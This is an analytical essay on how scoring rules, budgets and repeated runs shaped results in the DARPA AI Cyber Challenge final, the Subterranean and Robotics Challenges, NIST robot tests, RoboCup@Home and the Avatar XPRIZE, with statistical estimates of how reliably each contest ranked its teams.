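The challenges used real programs, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The most detailed account is *SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who include organisers and members of three of the teams. They count 48 scored challenges based on 24 projects, which ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. In 16 challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the program, and in the other 32, a system had to check a recent change to the program.

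The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in programs written in C and 23 in Java. They wrote most of them for the competition, using old flaws as inspiration, so that language models could not have learned the answers in training. Systems also earned points for real flaws already in the programs, and eight challenges contained no planted flaws. Nobody knows how many real flaws the programs had, so nobody can calculate what share of them the systems found.

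Both kinds of flaw counted only if a system could trigger them through test programs that came with the challenge. DARPA also banned shortcuts such as comparing the code with the public version of the same program, which would have revealed the planted changes, or looking for signs of the organisers' writing style.

### How the points worked

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) made a repair worth three times as much as finding the flaw:

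| Submission | Points at the start | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Proof: an input that triggers the flaw | 2 | 1 |
| Repair: a code change that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 6 | 3 |
| Assessment: a verdict on whether a report of a flaw is correct | 1 | 0.5 |

A system could also submit a bundle linking at least two of a proof, a repair and a report for the same flaw. A bundle with a proof and a repair earned half their combined points, plus 3 if it also included the right report. A wrong bundle lost points.

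The value of a submission fell steadily until the deadline, which was six hours for a recent change and twelve for a whole program. In a six-hour challenge, waiting an hour lowered a repair's score by half a point. This time pressure was mild, so a system had good reason to spend the hour on checks that made the repair noticeably more likely to be right.

A repair had to withstand every proof of the flaw that any team or the organisers had produced. In *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits, which came second, wrote that it expected this rule to reward repairs that remove the cause of a flaw instead of blocking one input. But the rule also made a team's score depend on its rivals. In *AIxCC finals* (2025), the company pointed out that one team's proof could defeat another team's repair and lower that team's accuracy.

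DARPA didn't cap the number of submissions, as it had in the Subterranean Challenge. Instead, it multiplied the points for each challenge by an accuracy multiplier:

challenge score = [1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>] × (proofs + repairs + assessments + bundles)

Here *r* is the share of a system's counted submissions that were correct. A system that was right 90% of the time lost 0.01% of its points. At 50% it lost 6%, at 40% it lost 13%, and at 25% it lost 32%. Duplicate repairs counted as wrong, but duplicate proofs did not. Repairs that failed the tests of the program's normal functions also did not count as wrong, because developers often revise a repair after such a failure.

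The formula at least gave no reward for inaction. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, one competitor's simulation suggested that a system that did nothing would have come third, according to *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019).

### When was a doubtful repair worth submitting?

Suppose a system is halfway through a challenge, where everything is worth 75% of its starting value. It submits a proof, a repair and a bundle for one flaw, and a proof for a second flaw. All four are correct and earn 1.5 + 4.5 + 3 + 1.5 = 10.5 points. It also has a repair for the second flaw, but this one may not work. Its score for the challenge depends on what it does next:

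| Choice | If the repair works | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it back | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Submit it alone | 15.0 | 10.48 |
| Submit it and bundle it with the proof | 18.0 | 9.63 |

Submitting a wrong repair on its own lowers *r* from 1 to 0.8, which lowers the score by 0.02 points, so a repair is worth submitting if it has at least a 1 in 270 chance of working. Bundling the repair is riskier, because a wrong bundle loses 0.75 points and counts as another wrong submission. It is worth doing only if the repair has at least a 22% chance of working.

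The multiplier gets stricter as errors accumulate. If the system had already made four wrong submissions in this challenge, the repair would still need only a 7% chance of being correct to be worth submitting alone. DARPA wanted the multiplier to cancel any gain from inaccurate submissions, but here it would reward a system for sending a maintainer about 13 bad repairs for every good one. Maintainers already get too many bad submissions. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that curl closed its bug bounty programme after unconfirmed, AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers.

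A team that made many errors could still lose a lot of points. Only 20 of the 63 counted repairs from Theori, a team of AI researchers and security professionals, were correct, and the multiplier reduced its score by 16.3 points. Without any penalties, Theori would have come second instead of third and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million. Zhang and colleagues find that most of its errors came in bursts on a few challenges, probably because its software did not remove duplicates well enough. Since DARPA calculated accuracy separately for each challenge, these bursts did not reduce Theori's points on other challenges.

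### Budgets for computing and models

Each team in the AI Cyber Challenge final had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for commercial language models, whereas teams in the Subterranean Challenge's Systems contest could spend as much as they liked on robots. If a system exceeded either budget, nothing it submitted afterwards would count. Teams therefore had to decide how much to spend on each challenge without knowing how hard the later ones would be.

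The winner, Team Atlanta, came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team's software divided the remaining money among the challenges still to come and gave each part of the system its own spending limit. The team planned to use both budgets in full but spent only $29,400 on models. No team exhausted either budget, so the caps probably limited scores less than the teams' own caution and technical faults did.

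Teams that placed higher spent more on models, except that the fourth-place team spent more than the third-place team. A system that crashed stopped both spending and scoring, so the pattern doesn't show that spending more would have raised a team's score.

The caps also applied only to the round. For development, each team received $100,000 of computing and $150,000 of model credits, but Kim and colleagues say teams could pay for more model use themselves. A richer team could therefore still test its system more thoroughly.

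### Changes after the semifinal

Zhang and colleagues describe two problems in the semifinal that the organisers corrected for the final. In the semifinal, a system could score for repairing a flaw only if it had itself proved that the flaw existed, which disadvantaged systems that were better at repairing flaws than finding them. The final dropped this requirement. Teams had also spent a lot of effort adapting their systems to each program, so the final used the standard format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software.

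There were other changes:

- The final added bundles and assessments of reports.
- It dropped a "diversity multiplier" that appears in DARPA's *ASC Procedures and Scoring Guide v3* (2024).
- Teams managed their own cloud computers instead of working in a restricted environment.
- Three unscored rehearsals came before the scored round, and teams got their data back after each one.

The rehearsals exposed serious faults. Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* reports that the company's system, Buttercup, did best in the first rehearsal and "crashed hard" in the second.

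### Results and the cost of a success

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems had found 37% and repaired 25%. The improvement is large, but its cause is hard to say because the programs, rules and available models had all changed. The percentages pool the results of all the teams, and no single system did as well.

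DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. It also reported 18 real flaws, with repairs for 11, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, with repairs for 12. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, says that an outside company eventually confirmed 27 issues.

The scores and spending in the table come from Zhang and colleagues, and the numbers of correct repairs were calculated from their accuracy figures. The flaws include some that were not planted.

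| Team | Score | Flaws proved | Correct repairs | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
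| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, which Andrew Carney, who ran the programme, defines as the cost of one successful proof, repair, assessment or bundle (Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). The teams spent $359,000 in total, so $152 implies about 2,360 successes. But the accuracy figures imply only about 430 correct submissions once duplicates are removed, or more than $800 each. DARPA probably counted duplicates, since Lacrosse's system alone produced over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

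Dividing the total cost by the 43 planted flaws that at least one team repaired gives about $8,300 per flaw. This overestimates the cost for a single system, because the seven teams often paid to repair the same flaw. None of these figures includes development costs.

### A week without repairs

The ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the gap between the scores. Trail of Bits and Theori competed well early but then almost stopped scoring, probably because the Wireshark challenge filled their disks with about a terabyte of files. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug proved nearly as many flaws as the winner but came sixth, largely because of a bug in the code that submitted its repairs.

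Even the winning system, Team Atlanta's, failed without warning on every challenge based on one Java project. The team says on its website that it felt more relief than excitement at winning because the contest demanded so much reliability.

To see how hard the challenges were, Zhang and colleagues later tested standard tools on the planted flaws. Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs, found 34 of the 63. Two general-purpose repair agents, which were given the proofs in advance, correctly repaired 31 and 33. The researchers conclude that a system that applied such tools reliably would have finished in the top three.

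This is plausible, but the tools ran under laboratory conditions and did not have to handle several challenges at once. Many of the researchers also belonged to Team Atlanta, whose main advantage was that its system kept running. Still, the teams' own post-mortems describe the same kinds of breakdown.

Making reliability count was reasonable, since a maintainer has little use for a system that crashes. But it makes the scores poor evidence of how well the systems found and repaired flaws. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a low score came from weak methods, an outage or a poor strategy.

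The same tests showed why the organisers needed to inspect repairs by hand. Experts found that 38% to 46% of the agents' repairs that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did in ways the tests did not cover.

### What teams built for these rules

Kim and colleagues based their design on the conditions of the contest. They wanted a system that could handle several challenges at once, keep working when one part failed and use its whole budget. The system had overlapping methods for finding flaws and eight different repair agents. According to incomplete logs, one general module supplied 71% of its verified proofs, and two modules specialised in C and Java supplied nearly all the rest. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper about the repair agents, also links the need for robustness to the rule that teams could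 not touch their systems after the start.

Every team submitted new proofs as soon as possible. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which reduced the value of proofs over time but did not count duplicates against accuracy. Repairs required more care because duplicates did count as errors, and four teams looked for the smallest set of repairs that would stop all known crashes. Three teams sometimes attempted repairs without a proof but held them back until later in the challenge to limit the penalties.

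Team Atlanta never submitted a repair without a proof, although the rules allowed it. The team says it did this to keep its repairs precise. Shellphish, an academic team, was even more cautious. It waited at least an hour before submitting repairs and fuzzed the repaired program for five minutes. All 11 of its counted repairs were correct, but they earned less than a third as many points as Team Atlanta's. The scoring gave little reward for that much caution, since Team Atlanta lost only 0.4 points to the accuracy multiplier despite six wrong repairs. Shellphish also had technical faults, so caution probably explains only part of the difference.

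Caution also affected the assessments, in which teams judged whether 13 reports were correct. Eight were correct and five were false. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits called a report correct only if it matched one of their proofs and otherwise gave no answer, so they could never identify a false one. 42-b3yond-6ug had a language model judge all 13 and got 10 right, while Shellphish got nine. A system that called every report correct would have got eight right, so these scores are weak evidence that the systems could tell correct reports from false ones.

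How much teams relied on language models rather than conventional analysis depended more on their views than on the scoring. Trail of Bits followed fixed procedures and used language models only where conventional tools fell short. It avoided the most expensive models because it thought cheaper ones could handle well-defined subtasks. Theori gave its agents much more freedom, and 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing. These three teams finished second, third and sixth, but their breakdowns make it impossible to say which approach was best.

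There is better evidence that combining the methods helped. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 planted flaws that fuzzing alone had missed in the researchers' tests. Zhang and colleagues credit this mostly to language models, which were particularly useful for checking recent changes and working out what input a program would accept. But they did not test the systems without the models, so they can't say exactly how much the models contributed.

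### Criticisms

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, found the flaws planted in his program rather straightforward and not deeply hidden. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025) he argues that future contests need harder flaws, but acknowledges that he had not looked closely at other programs and that harder flaws would mean more work for the organisers. He suspects that the teams' main difficulty was telling the planted flaws from the many other possible problems their tools reported. The standard tools' results support his view that many flaws were not especially hard, although all seven systems failed on nine of the 63.

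Zhang and colleagues criticise the contest's data. The organisers collected logs mainly for scoring and live monitoring, so the logs often don't show why a system failed. The researchers recommend recording intermediate steps and entering a baseline system built by the organisers. They also propose a separate contest with tighter spending limits, since hundreds of dollars of computing per challenge is far more than a volunteer maintainer can usually spend. Another contest for openly available models would give teams a reason to develop them, because commercial models were the safer choice under the 2025 rules.

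### What became of the systems

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source, and all seven are in DARPA's *Open Source Archive*. It offered another $1.4 million in prizes. According to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*, that money would go only to teams that showed they had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects.

More than half a year later, Chin and colleagues found the released systems largely unusable outside their original teams. The systems depended on cloud computers that DARPA had shut down after the final, and nobody could easily combine one team's repair software with another team's method of finding flaws. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines. The rules contributed to this problem by requiring every team to build for Microsoft's Azure cloud.

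"Largely unusable" may be a little harsh, since three teams had released standalone versions and a fourth had published instructions for running its system locally. Chin and colleagues were also presenting their own solution, a common framework for running such systems on ordinary computers. They moved Team Atlanta's system to it and found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them serious, in eight projects. So the winning methods were useful outside the contest, but only after someone rebuilt the software around them.

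Researchers have also reused the challenges. Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, turned contest data into a public leaderboard for language models, and *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) uses some of the Java flaws to compare repair systems. Other people can now repeat these tests, which was rarely possible with a robot course. But because the flaws are public, later models may have seen the answers in training, which the organisers had tried to prevent by writing new flaws.

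## How reliably the contests ranked teams

Most of these contests awarded prizes based on one or two runs. The winners earned their money under the published rules, but they may not have had the best systems. If every team had run the same robots again the next day, the order might have been different. A different order is more likely when the gaps between teams are small and luck has a large effect on a single run.

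### Five points in the Subterranean Final

The eight teams in the Prize Round of the Subterranean Challenge scored 23, 23, 18, 17, 13, 7, 2 and 2 out of 40, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*. The simplest way to estimate the luck in these scores is to treat each artifact as a separate toss of a weighted coin. If a team has a probability *p* of scoring each artifact, the standard deviation of its score (the usual measure of how much it would vary between runs) is

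√(40*p*(1 − *p*))

This gives a standard deviation of 3.1 points for both CERBERUS, which scored 23 out of 40, and MARBLE, which scored 18. Luck affects both scores, so the standard deviation of the difference between them is larger, √(3.1² + 3.1²) or about 4.4. The five-point gap is therefore 1.1 standard deviations. Two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart more than a quarter of the time.

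A common convention is to call a difference real only if it reaches two standard deviations. Averaging over several runs helps, because the standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs:

| Teams compared | Gap in points | Gap in standard deviations | Runs per team needed to reach two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS and CoSTAR | 10 | 2.3 | 1 |
| CERBERUS and Explorer | 6 | 1.4 | 3 |
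| CERBERUS and MARBLE | 5 | 1.1 | 4 |
| MARBLE and Explorer | 1 | 0.2 | about 80 |

On this model, the Final separated the top teams from the bottom ones but gave little evidence about the order of the first four. MARBLE won $500,000 for third place, while Explorer came fourth and won nothing. Confirming the difference between them would take about 80 runs each. A different measure might also have changed the order. Carnegie Mellon University, which co-led Explorer, reports that the team's robots explored more of the course than any other team's.

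### Artifacts are not coin tosses

The model is wrong in two ways that have opposite effects. It understates the role of luck because artifacts cluster by area, so a robot that gets stuck early can miss several at once. CERBERUS's four walking robots contributed 8, 8, 6 and 1 of its 23 points. If one of the best two had failed at the gate, the team could have lost more than its lead over MARBLE, although the supervisor would probably have sent another robot to cover some of the same ground. *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reports that CSIRO Data61 missed 17 artifacts, nine of which its robots never passed.

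In the six supervised runs of the experiment by Robinson and colleagues, the number of artifacts found varied about as much as the coin-toss model predicts. In the six autonomous runs, the standard deviation was 3.2 artifacts, about twice the predicted 1.5. Nearly all of the excess came from the run in which a robot stopped exploring just beyond a narrow opening. If chance variation in the Final was also twice what the model predicts, the gap between CERBERUS and MARBLE would shrink to 0.6 standard deviations, and each team would need 13 runs for it to reach two.

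But every team faced the same artifacts, and some were much easier than others. An artifact just inside the gate adds a point to almost every score, and one that no robot can reach adds nothing, so neither adds luck to the comparison. Suppose 15 of the 40 were certain for both teams, 10 were impossible and only 15 were in doubt. The same five-point gap would then be 2.0 standard deviations, and a single run would be enough to rank the two teams. Nobody has published the repeated runs that would show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

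Neither version of the model allows for a breakdown that affects a whole run. CoSTAR's 13 points look clearly worse than CERBERUS's 23, but *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), the team's own account, attributes the low score to unexpected failures in the robots' locomotion systems. The team reports that it deployed its robots as intended in only one of its three runs at the Final, the second preliminary run, and blames its problems on losing access to its laboratory and robots during the pandemic. The low score does count against CoSTAR's reliability, but a run with 40 artifacts tests only once whether the robots will start properly.

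### Half a minute and a million dollars

CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 tied on points, and CERBERUS won because it scored its last point with more than a minute left, while CSIRO Data61 scored its last with 25 seconds left. The winner received $2 million and the runner-up $1 million (DARPA, 2021). Kottege and colleagues judged that their team, CSIRO Data61, was one minute, one centimetre or one more report away from first place.

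This tie-break makes some sense, because when two teams finish with the same total, the time of the last point shows how quickly each reached it. But it depends on a single report and on when a person sent it. In the last seven minutes, CERBERUS's supervisor gave the robots no new places to explore and only chose which of the detections already received to submit. CSIRO Data61 scored its last point when one of its robots got close enough to collect data from another that had fallen. A slightly different order of submissions, or a slightly faster drive, could have reversed the result.

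If the teams had still been tied, DARPA would have compared the times of their first successful reports, and then the times at which their first robots entered the course. The last tiebreaker mostly measures how quickly a crew can send in its first robot. These rules are fine for awarding a prize if everyone knows them beforehand, but as a measurement of the teams' performance, the result was a tie.

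Counting the preliminary runs would have changed the winner. CSIRO Data61 scored 7 and 8 points in them and CERBERUS scored 7 and 6, so CSIRO Data61 leads by 38 points to 36 over all three runs. This is weak evidence that it was the better team, because luck could easily account for two points and both teams were protecting their robots for the Prize Round. On the second day, for instance, CERBERUS did not let any robot explore beyond radio range. Both teams would have taken more risks if the preliminary points had counted.

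### Two days at the Robotics Challenge Finals

New Atlas confirms that only each team's better day counted at the Robotics Challenge Finals. The table gives the daily scores of six of the top seven teams. Pellerin (2015) reports Tartan Rescue's first-day score, and Scientific American gives the leaders on each day. Entries marked "at most" are upper limits inferred from the standings.

| Team | First day (of 8) | Second day (of 8) | Score that counted |
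|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | at most 7 | 8 | 8 |
| IHMC | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Tartan Rescue | 8 | no improvement | 8 |
| NimbRo Rescue | 7 | at most 7 | 7 |
| RoboSimian | 7 | at most 7 | 7 |
| WPI-CMU | 7 | 7 | 7 |

After the first day, Tartan Rescue led, followed by NimbRo Rescue and RoboSimian. By the end of the second day, KAIST and IHMC had overtaken all three. If the contest had ended after the first day, Tartan Rescue would have won $2 million instead of $500,000.

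Atkeson and colleagues say that Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP, had two very different runs, while WPI-CMU's cautious Atlas performed essentially the same way both times. The scoring rule did not penalize CHIMP for its inconsistency. IHMC placed second and WPI-CMU seventh, although their two-day totals differed by only one point, 15 to 14.

Counting only the better of two runs favours teams whose results vary. A robot that succeeds 60% of the time has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, but only a 36% chance of succeeding both times. Under a scoring rule like the Tunnel Circuit's, a more variable team can even beat one with a higher average.

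Counting the better run also makes it hard to tell the best teams apart. NimbRo Rescue and RoboSimian did not attempt the stairs, so only five of the top seven teams could have scored 8. If all five were equally good and had a 90% chance at each task, each would have a 43% chance of a perfect run and a 68% chance of at least one in two days. On average, 3.4 of the five would score 8, and three actually did. The difference between the perfect scores and the scores of 7 is therefore about what luck alone would produce. Time decided the order of the perfect teams, and KAIST's six-minute lead over IHMC also comes from a single run by each team.

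Some contests count the last run instead. In the semi-finals of RoboSub, a contest for autonomous underwater robots, a team gives up its points as soon as it starts another run, according to RoboNation's *4.2 Autonomy Challenge Scoring*. A team can keep a good score by stopping, so with two attempts, a robot that succeeds 60% of the time still gets credit 84% of the time if its team tries again only after a failure. The rule makes a difference when a run has gone moderately well and the team has to decide whether to risk those points. In RoboSub's finals, the best run counts.

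### Did the order last?

Team rankings in the Robotics Challenge were more consistent between events than they would have been if scores mostly reflected luck. Robohub notes that half of the top six teams in 2015 held the same rank as at the Trials in 2013. Stronger evidence comes from the six Atlas teams with scores at every stage. Their order at the Finals differed from their order in the simulator by one swap between adjacent teams. Only six of the 720 possible orders are that close to the original, so chance alone would give such a result less than 1% of the time. A single ranking can evidently be informative about teams with a wide range of ability, even if it can't separate teams ranked next to each other.

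The Subterranean Challenge gives the opposite picture. Here are the six leading teams at the Tunnel Circuit, with scores from DARPA (2019), and their results at the Final:

| Team | Tunnel Circuit, 2019 | Final, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | 25 (1st) | 17 (4th) |
| CoSTAR | 11 (2nd) | 13 (5th) |
| CTU-CRAS | 10 (3rd) | 7 (6th) |
| MARBLE | 9 (4th) | 18 (3rd) |
| CSIRO Data61 | 7 (5th) | 23 (2nd) |
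| CERBERUS | 5 (6th) | 23 (1st) |

The six teams' order in the Tunnel Circuit was almost reversed in 2021, with a rank correlation of −0.77 (1 means an identical order and −1 an exact reversal). With so few teams, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the result doesn't show that being good in tunnels was a handicap. Luck in the runs is also unlikely to be the main reason for the change, since Explorer won the Tunnel Circuit by 14 points. Two years of development and a broader course probably mattered more. Still, predicting the best team in 2021 from the Tunnel Circuit results would have been less accurate than guessing.

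### Ten out of ten

The standard tests that NIST develops for ASTM International deal with luck by repeating a short task many times. For tests such as climbing stairs, NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* sets out this procedure:

1. The robot does ten repetitions. If it succeeds every time, the test administrator can stop there and make the task harder.
2. If it fails at all, it does ten more. One failure in 20 is acceptable.
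3. Otherwise it continues to 30, where up to three failures are acceptable.

The reasoning behind the first step is simple. A robot with reliability *R* succeeds *n* times in a row with probability *R*<sup>*n*</sup>. If that probability is very low, a perfect record is hard to explain unless the robot is more reliable than *R*. So *n* successes without a failure support, at confidence *C*, a reliability of at least

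(1 − *C*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

| Successes without a failure | Reliability supported at 80% confidence | At 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 45% | 22% |
| 5 | 72% | 55% |
| 10 | 85% | 74% |
| 30 | 95% | 90% |

NIST describes its standard as 80% reliability with 80% confidence, but a sample form in the same guide gives 85% reliability. The 85% figure is correct for ten successes in ten trials, while 80% fits the whole procedure, which gives a robot three chances to pass. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time would pass at one of the three stages just under 20% of the time, as 80% confidence requires.

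Like best-of-two scoring, the procedure lets a developer discard bad results, because it can repeat a test as often as it likes and withhold the data. Any later attempt must run to the full 30 repetitions, but one retry still raises the chance of passing from 20% to 29% for a robot that succeeds in 80% of repetitions. If the developer withholds the data, NIST marks the test "abstained", and the guide advises buyers who need that ability to treat it as a failure. The developer also chooses an expert operator, so the result is closer to the best a robot can do than to what a typical fire brigade would get.

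These tests are practical because most take less than an hour, and a robot can complete 20 to 30 of them in under a week. RoboCup Rescue uses the same approach in its test lanes, where a new trial starts every half hour and teams get as many as time allows, according to RoboCup (2025).

### The case for a single run

Repeating a whole mission takes much more time. According to an article on vLex, the labyrinth for the Subterranean Final took weeks to build. Eight one-hour runs, with the work between them, filled a long day. Four runs per team would have taken about four such days, and thirteen nearly two weeks, with robots wearing out along the way. DARPA could have counted the preliminary runs without adding any more, but teams could not then have tried their robots on the course without risking points.

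Short tests also can't replace a mission, because a robot may fail during one in ways that no separate test would reveal. In the Prize Round, for example, a disabled robot blocked the only route CSIRO Data61's robots still had to a large cavern.

More runs at the same site would not be fully independent either, because teams learn the site. CSIRO Data61 lost a walking robot on the same stretch of railway track in each of its preliminary runs. In the Prize Round, the team's supervisor steered the next walking robot away from that stretch. DARPA had altered the course between runs, but the tracks were still there. A fourth run would partly have measured how well the team knew the site, unless DARPA had built a new course.

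Another argument for single runs is that emergencies allow only one attempt. A robot that does well on its third try is of little use if the building has collapsed further by then. This is a good reason to penalise first-try failures, but it counts against best-of-two scoring. Atkeson and colleagues judge that, of the teams that attempted every task in 2015, only CHIMP, which came third, and their own robot, which came seventh, might have survived both days without human rescue.

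One attempt is not enough to measure reliability. Emergency planners need to know how often a robot succeeds on its first attempt at an unfamiliar site, and estimating that requires first attempts at many sites. A single success, even a perfect run, establishes with 80% confidence only that the robot's reliability is at least 20%.

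## What the rules can be credited with

Organisers often wrote rules to influence what teams would build. NIST, for instance, divided RoboCup Rescue scores by the number of operators because it wanted better interfaces and more autonomy. It is hard to tell how often this worked, since nobody has run the same contest twice with the same teams and only one rule changed. Three further contests help with the comparison:

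- **RoboCup@Home**, held since 2006, in which autonomous robots do household tasks in a mock apartment.
- **The ANA Avatar XPRIZE**, a contest for teleoperated robots that ran from 2018 to 2022, in which judges controlled the robots instead of team members.
- **The Beijing humanoid robot half-marathon**, first held in 2025, in which two-legged robots run 21.1 km with or without remote control.

| Contest | What earned a high rank | What teams knew of the course | Who could help during a run | What help cost | What teams built |
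|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert races, 2004–05 | Fastest complete route | Route file two hours before | Nobody | Banned | Learned perception; hand-edited routes |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | Fast, lawful driving | Road map at least a day before, missions five minutes before | Nobody from the team | Banned during missions | Route planners; software for traffic |
| RoboCup Rescue, 2003 | Victims found and mapped | Type of arena | Any number of operators | Score divided by (1 + *N*)² | Better operator displays; a few automatic maps |
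| RoboCup Rescue, 2026 | Success in test lanes | Almost everything except the maze | One operator | 1 point per traverse instead of 15 | Shape-changing robots; a home copy of the device that degrades the radio link |
| Robotics Challenge Finals, 2015 | Tasks done, then time | Most tasks and objects | A crew of operators | A poor link; ten minutes per reset | Legs combined with wheels; supervised autonomy |
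| euRathlon, 2015 | Achievements and autonomy | Tasks, but not the building's interior | A crew of operators | Lost autonomy points; penalties | Partnerships of specialists; radio relays |
| Subterranean Final, 2021 | Artifacts located | Artifact types, but not the layout | One supervisor, with a pit crew outside | No points | Mixed fleets that shared out the work |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 | Flaws proved and repaired | Format, but not the programs | Nobody | Banned | Scaffolds with overlapping methods |
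| RoboCup@Home, from 2008 | Steps of household tasks | Apartment seen during set-up days | Nobody by remote control | Banned | Wheeled robots, mostly with one arm |
| Avatar XPRIZE final, 2022 | Tasks done in order, judges' ratings, then time | Tasks and sample objects five months before | A judge as operator | No points | Wheeled robots; touch and force feedback |
| Beijing half-marathon, 2026 | Shortest weighted time | The route | A remote operator | Time multiplied by 1.2 | Fast humanoids, over a third of them autonomous |

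### Which designs came from the rules?

A team's own explanation is the most direct evidence that a rule influenced its choices. Stanford's engineers wrote that the speed they needed in the desert ruled out many classical techniques, and CERBERUS credits the single-supervisor rule with pushing teams towards autonomy. But teams usually write these explanations after a success, and sometimes the organiser funded them. An explanation is more convincing when the choice would make little sense outside the contest. For example, IHMC did not prepare for two of the eight tasks at the Robotics Challenge Trials, which made sense only because the scoring let teams skip tasks.

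A design change that follows a rule change within one series is often better evidence of a rule's effect, because much else stays the same from year to year. Matamoros, Seib and colleagues (2019), in *RoboCup@Home*, describe several such changes. Noise in the halls reached 85 decibels, so teams spoke to their robots through headsets. The organisers banned headsets to make the interaction more natural, and teams switched to directional microphones. The ban almost certainly caused the switch, but it did not make the robots good at understanding speech. By 2014 the robots failed to hear commands so often that the organisers tested hearing separately and let teams give commands in other ways.

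Rewards had less reliable effects than bans. In 2008, RoboCup@Home offered 12,000 points for specific abilities. Gesture recognition was worth 400 of them, and teams did not implement it. Object handling was worth 2,150, and many teams tried it, but the best score was 75. More points apparently led teams to try something difficult but did not enable them to do it. In *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home*, Matamoros, Seib and Paulus (2018) report that from 2015 the organisers added many new challenges, such as pouring and describing unfamiliar objects. Teams could skip these challenges and mostly did, even after the organisers raised the reward.

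A design that suits the rules is weak evidence that the rules led teams to choose it. Fifteen of the 17 Avatar XPRIZE finalists used wheels, which suited the long, flat course. But all the robots in RoboCup@Home also had wheels, so many laboratories would probably have chosen them anyway. The same doubt applies to flippers in RoboCup Rescue and to wheels at the Robotics Challenge.

### Money, shared robots and better sensors

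Funding can explain both an advanced design and a high score. Hauser, Watson and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition*, compared the technologies used in the final with the results. Robots with force feedback, which lets the operator feel forces on the robot's arm, scored on average three more task points out of ten. But their operators also rated picture and sound higher, which force feedback should not affect. The researchers, who include competitors, judges and organisers, therefore suspect that force feedback was partly a sign of a sophisticated, well-prepared team.

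The reported associations could also be due to chance. The study compared eight design features with two scores and 23 survey questions, a total of 200 comparisons, and accepted results that chance would produce one time in ten. About 20 such results would be expected even if no feature mattered, and the study lists 18. The survey answers are related to one another, so comparing 18 with 20 isn't an exact test, but any single association on the list is weak evidence that the feature mattered.

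Money also affects which teams can respond to a rule. The Avatar XPRIZE organisers changed the tasks considerably between the semifinals and the final. Hauser and colleagues say this favoured larger, well-funded teams that could tune their systems to the new course in a few months.

When organisers supply robots, the mix of designs is weaker evidence about the rules. The teams that got an Atlas from DARPA, for example, might not have chosen a two-legged robot if they had received the money instead.

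Better sensors and shared software can produce improvements that look like effects of the scoring. Cheap depth cameras such as Microsoft's Kinect, which measure the distance to each point in an image, made it much easier for RoboCup@Home robots to separate an object from the table beneath it. Over the same years, teams replaced their own basic software with ROS, a free set of robot programs. According to Matamoros and colleagues, two teams used ROS in 2010, and 80% of participants did in 2014. Neither the camera nor ROS came from a change in the league's rules.

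### Eight ways to charge for human help

The contests used eight main ways to limit help or make it costly:

- **A ban.** The score describes the system without an operator, but teams can move human work to before the start, as Carnegie Mellon did with its edited route. A ban can also end a run early that a small amount of help would have saved.
- **Lost time.** A ten-minute reset costs no points if a team has time to spare, but it can end a slow team's run.
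- **Lost points.** The organisers have to decide how much an intervention matters compared with a completed task, and the ranking may depend on their choice.
- **Limited bandwidth.** A slow link makes detailed remote control difficult, and nobody has to judge what counts as help. Teams can respond by compressing data instead of making the robot more independent.
- **A single operator.** This limits the total human attention available, so it matters more as a team adds robots. Better interfaces help as well as autonomy.
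- **Division by the number of operators.** An extra person is expensive for a team with many points and costs nothing for one with none.
- **A bonus for autonomy.** Teams can try autonomy and still earn the ordinary points if it fails, but they may collect the bonus for something that rarely works.
- **A time multiplier.** Fast and slow robots lose the same proportion of their time. The operator's help costs the same whether it is constant or occasional, so a team that has chosen remote control has no reason to use it sparingly.

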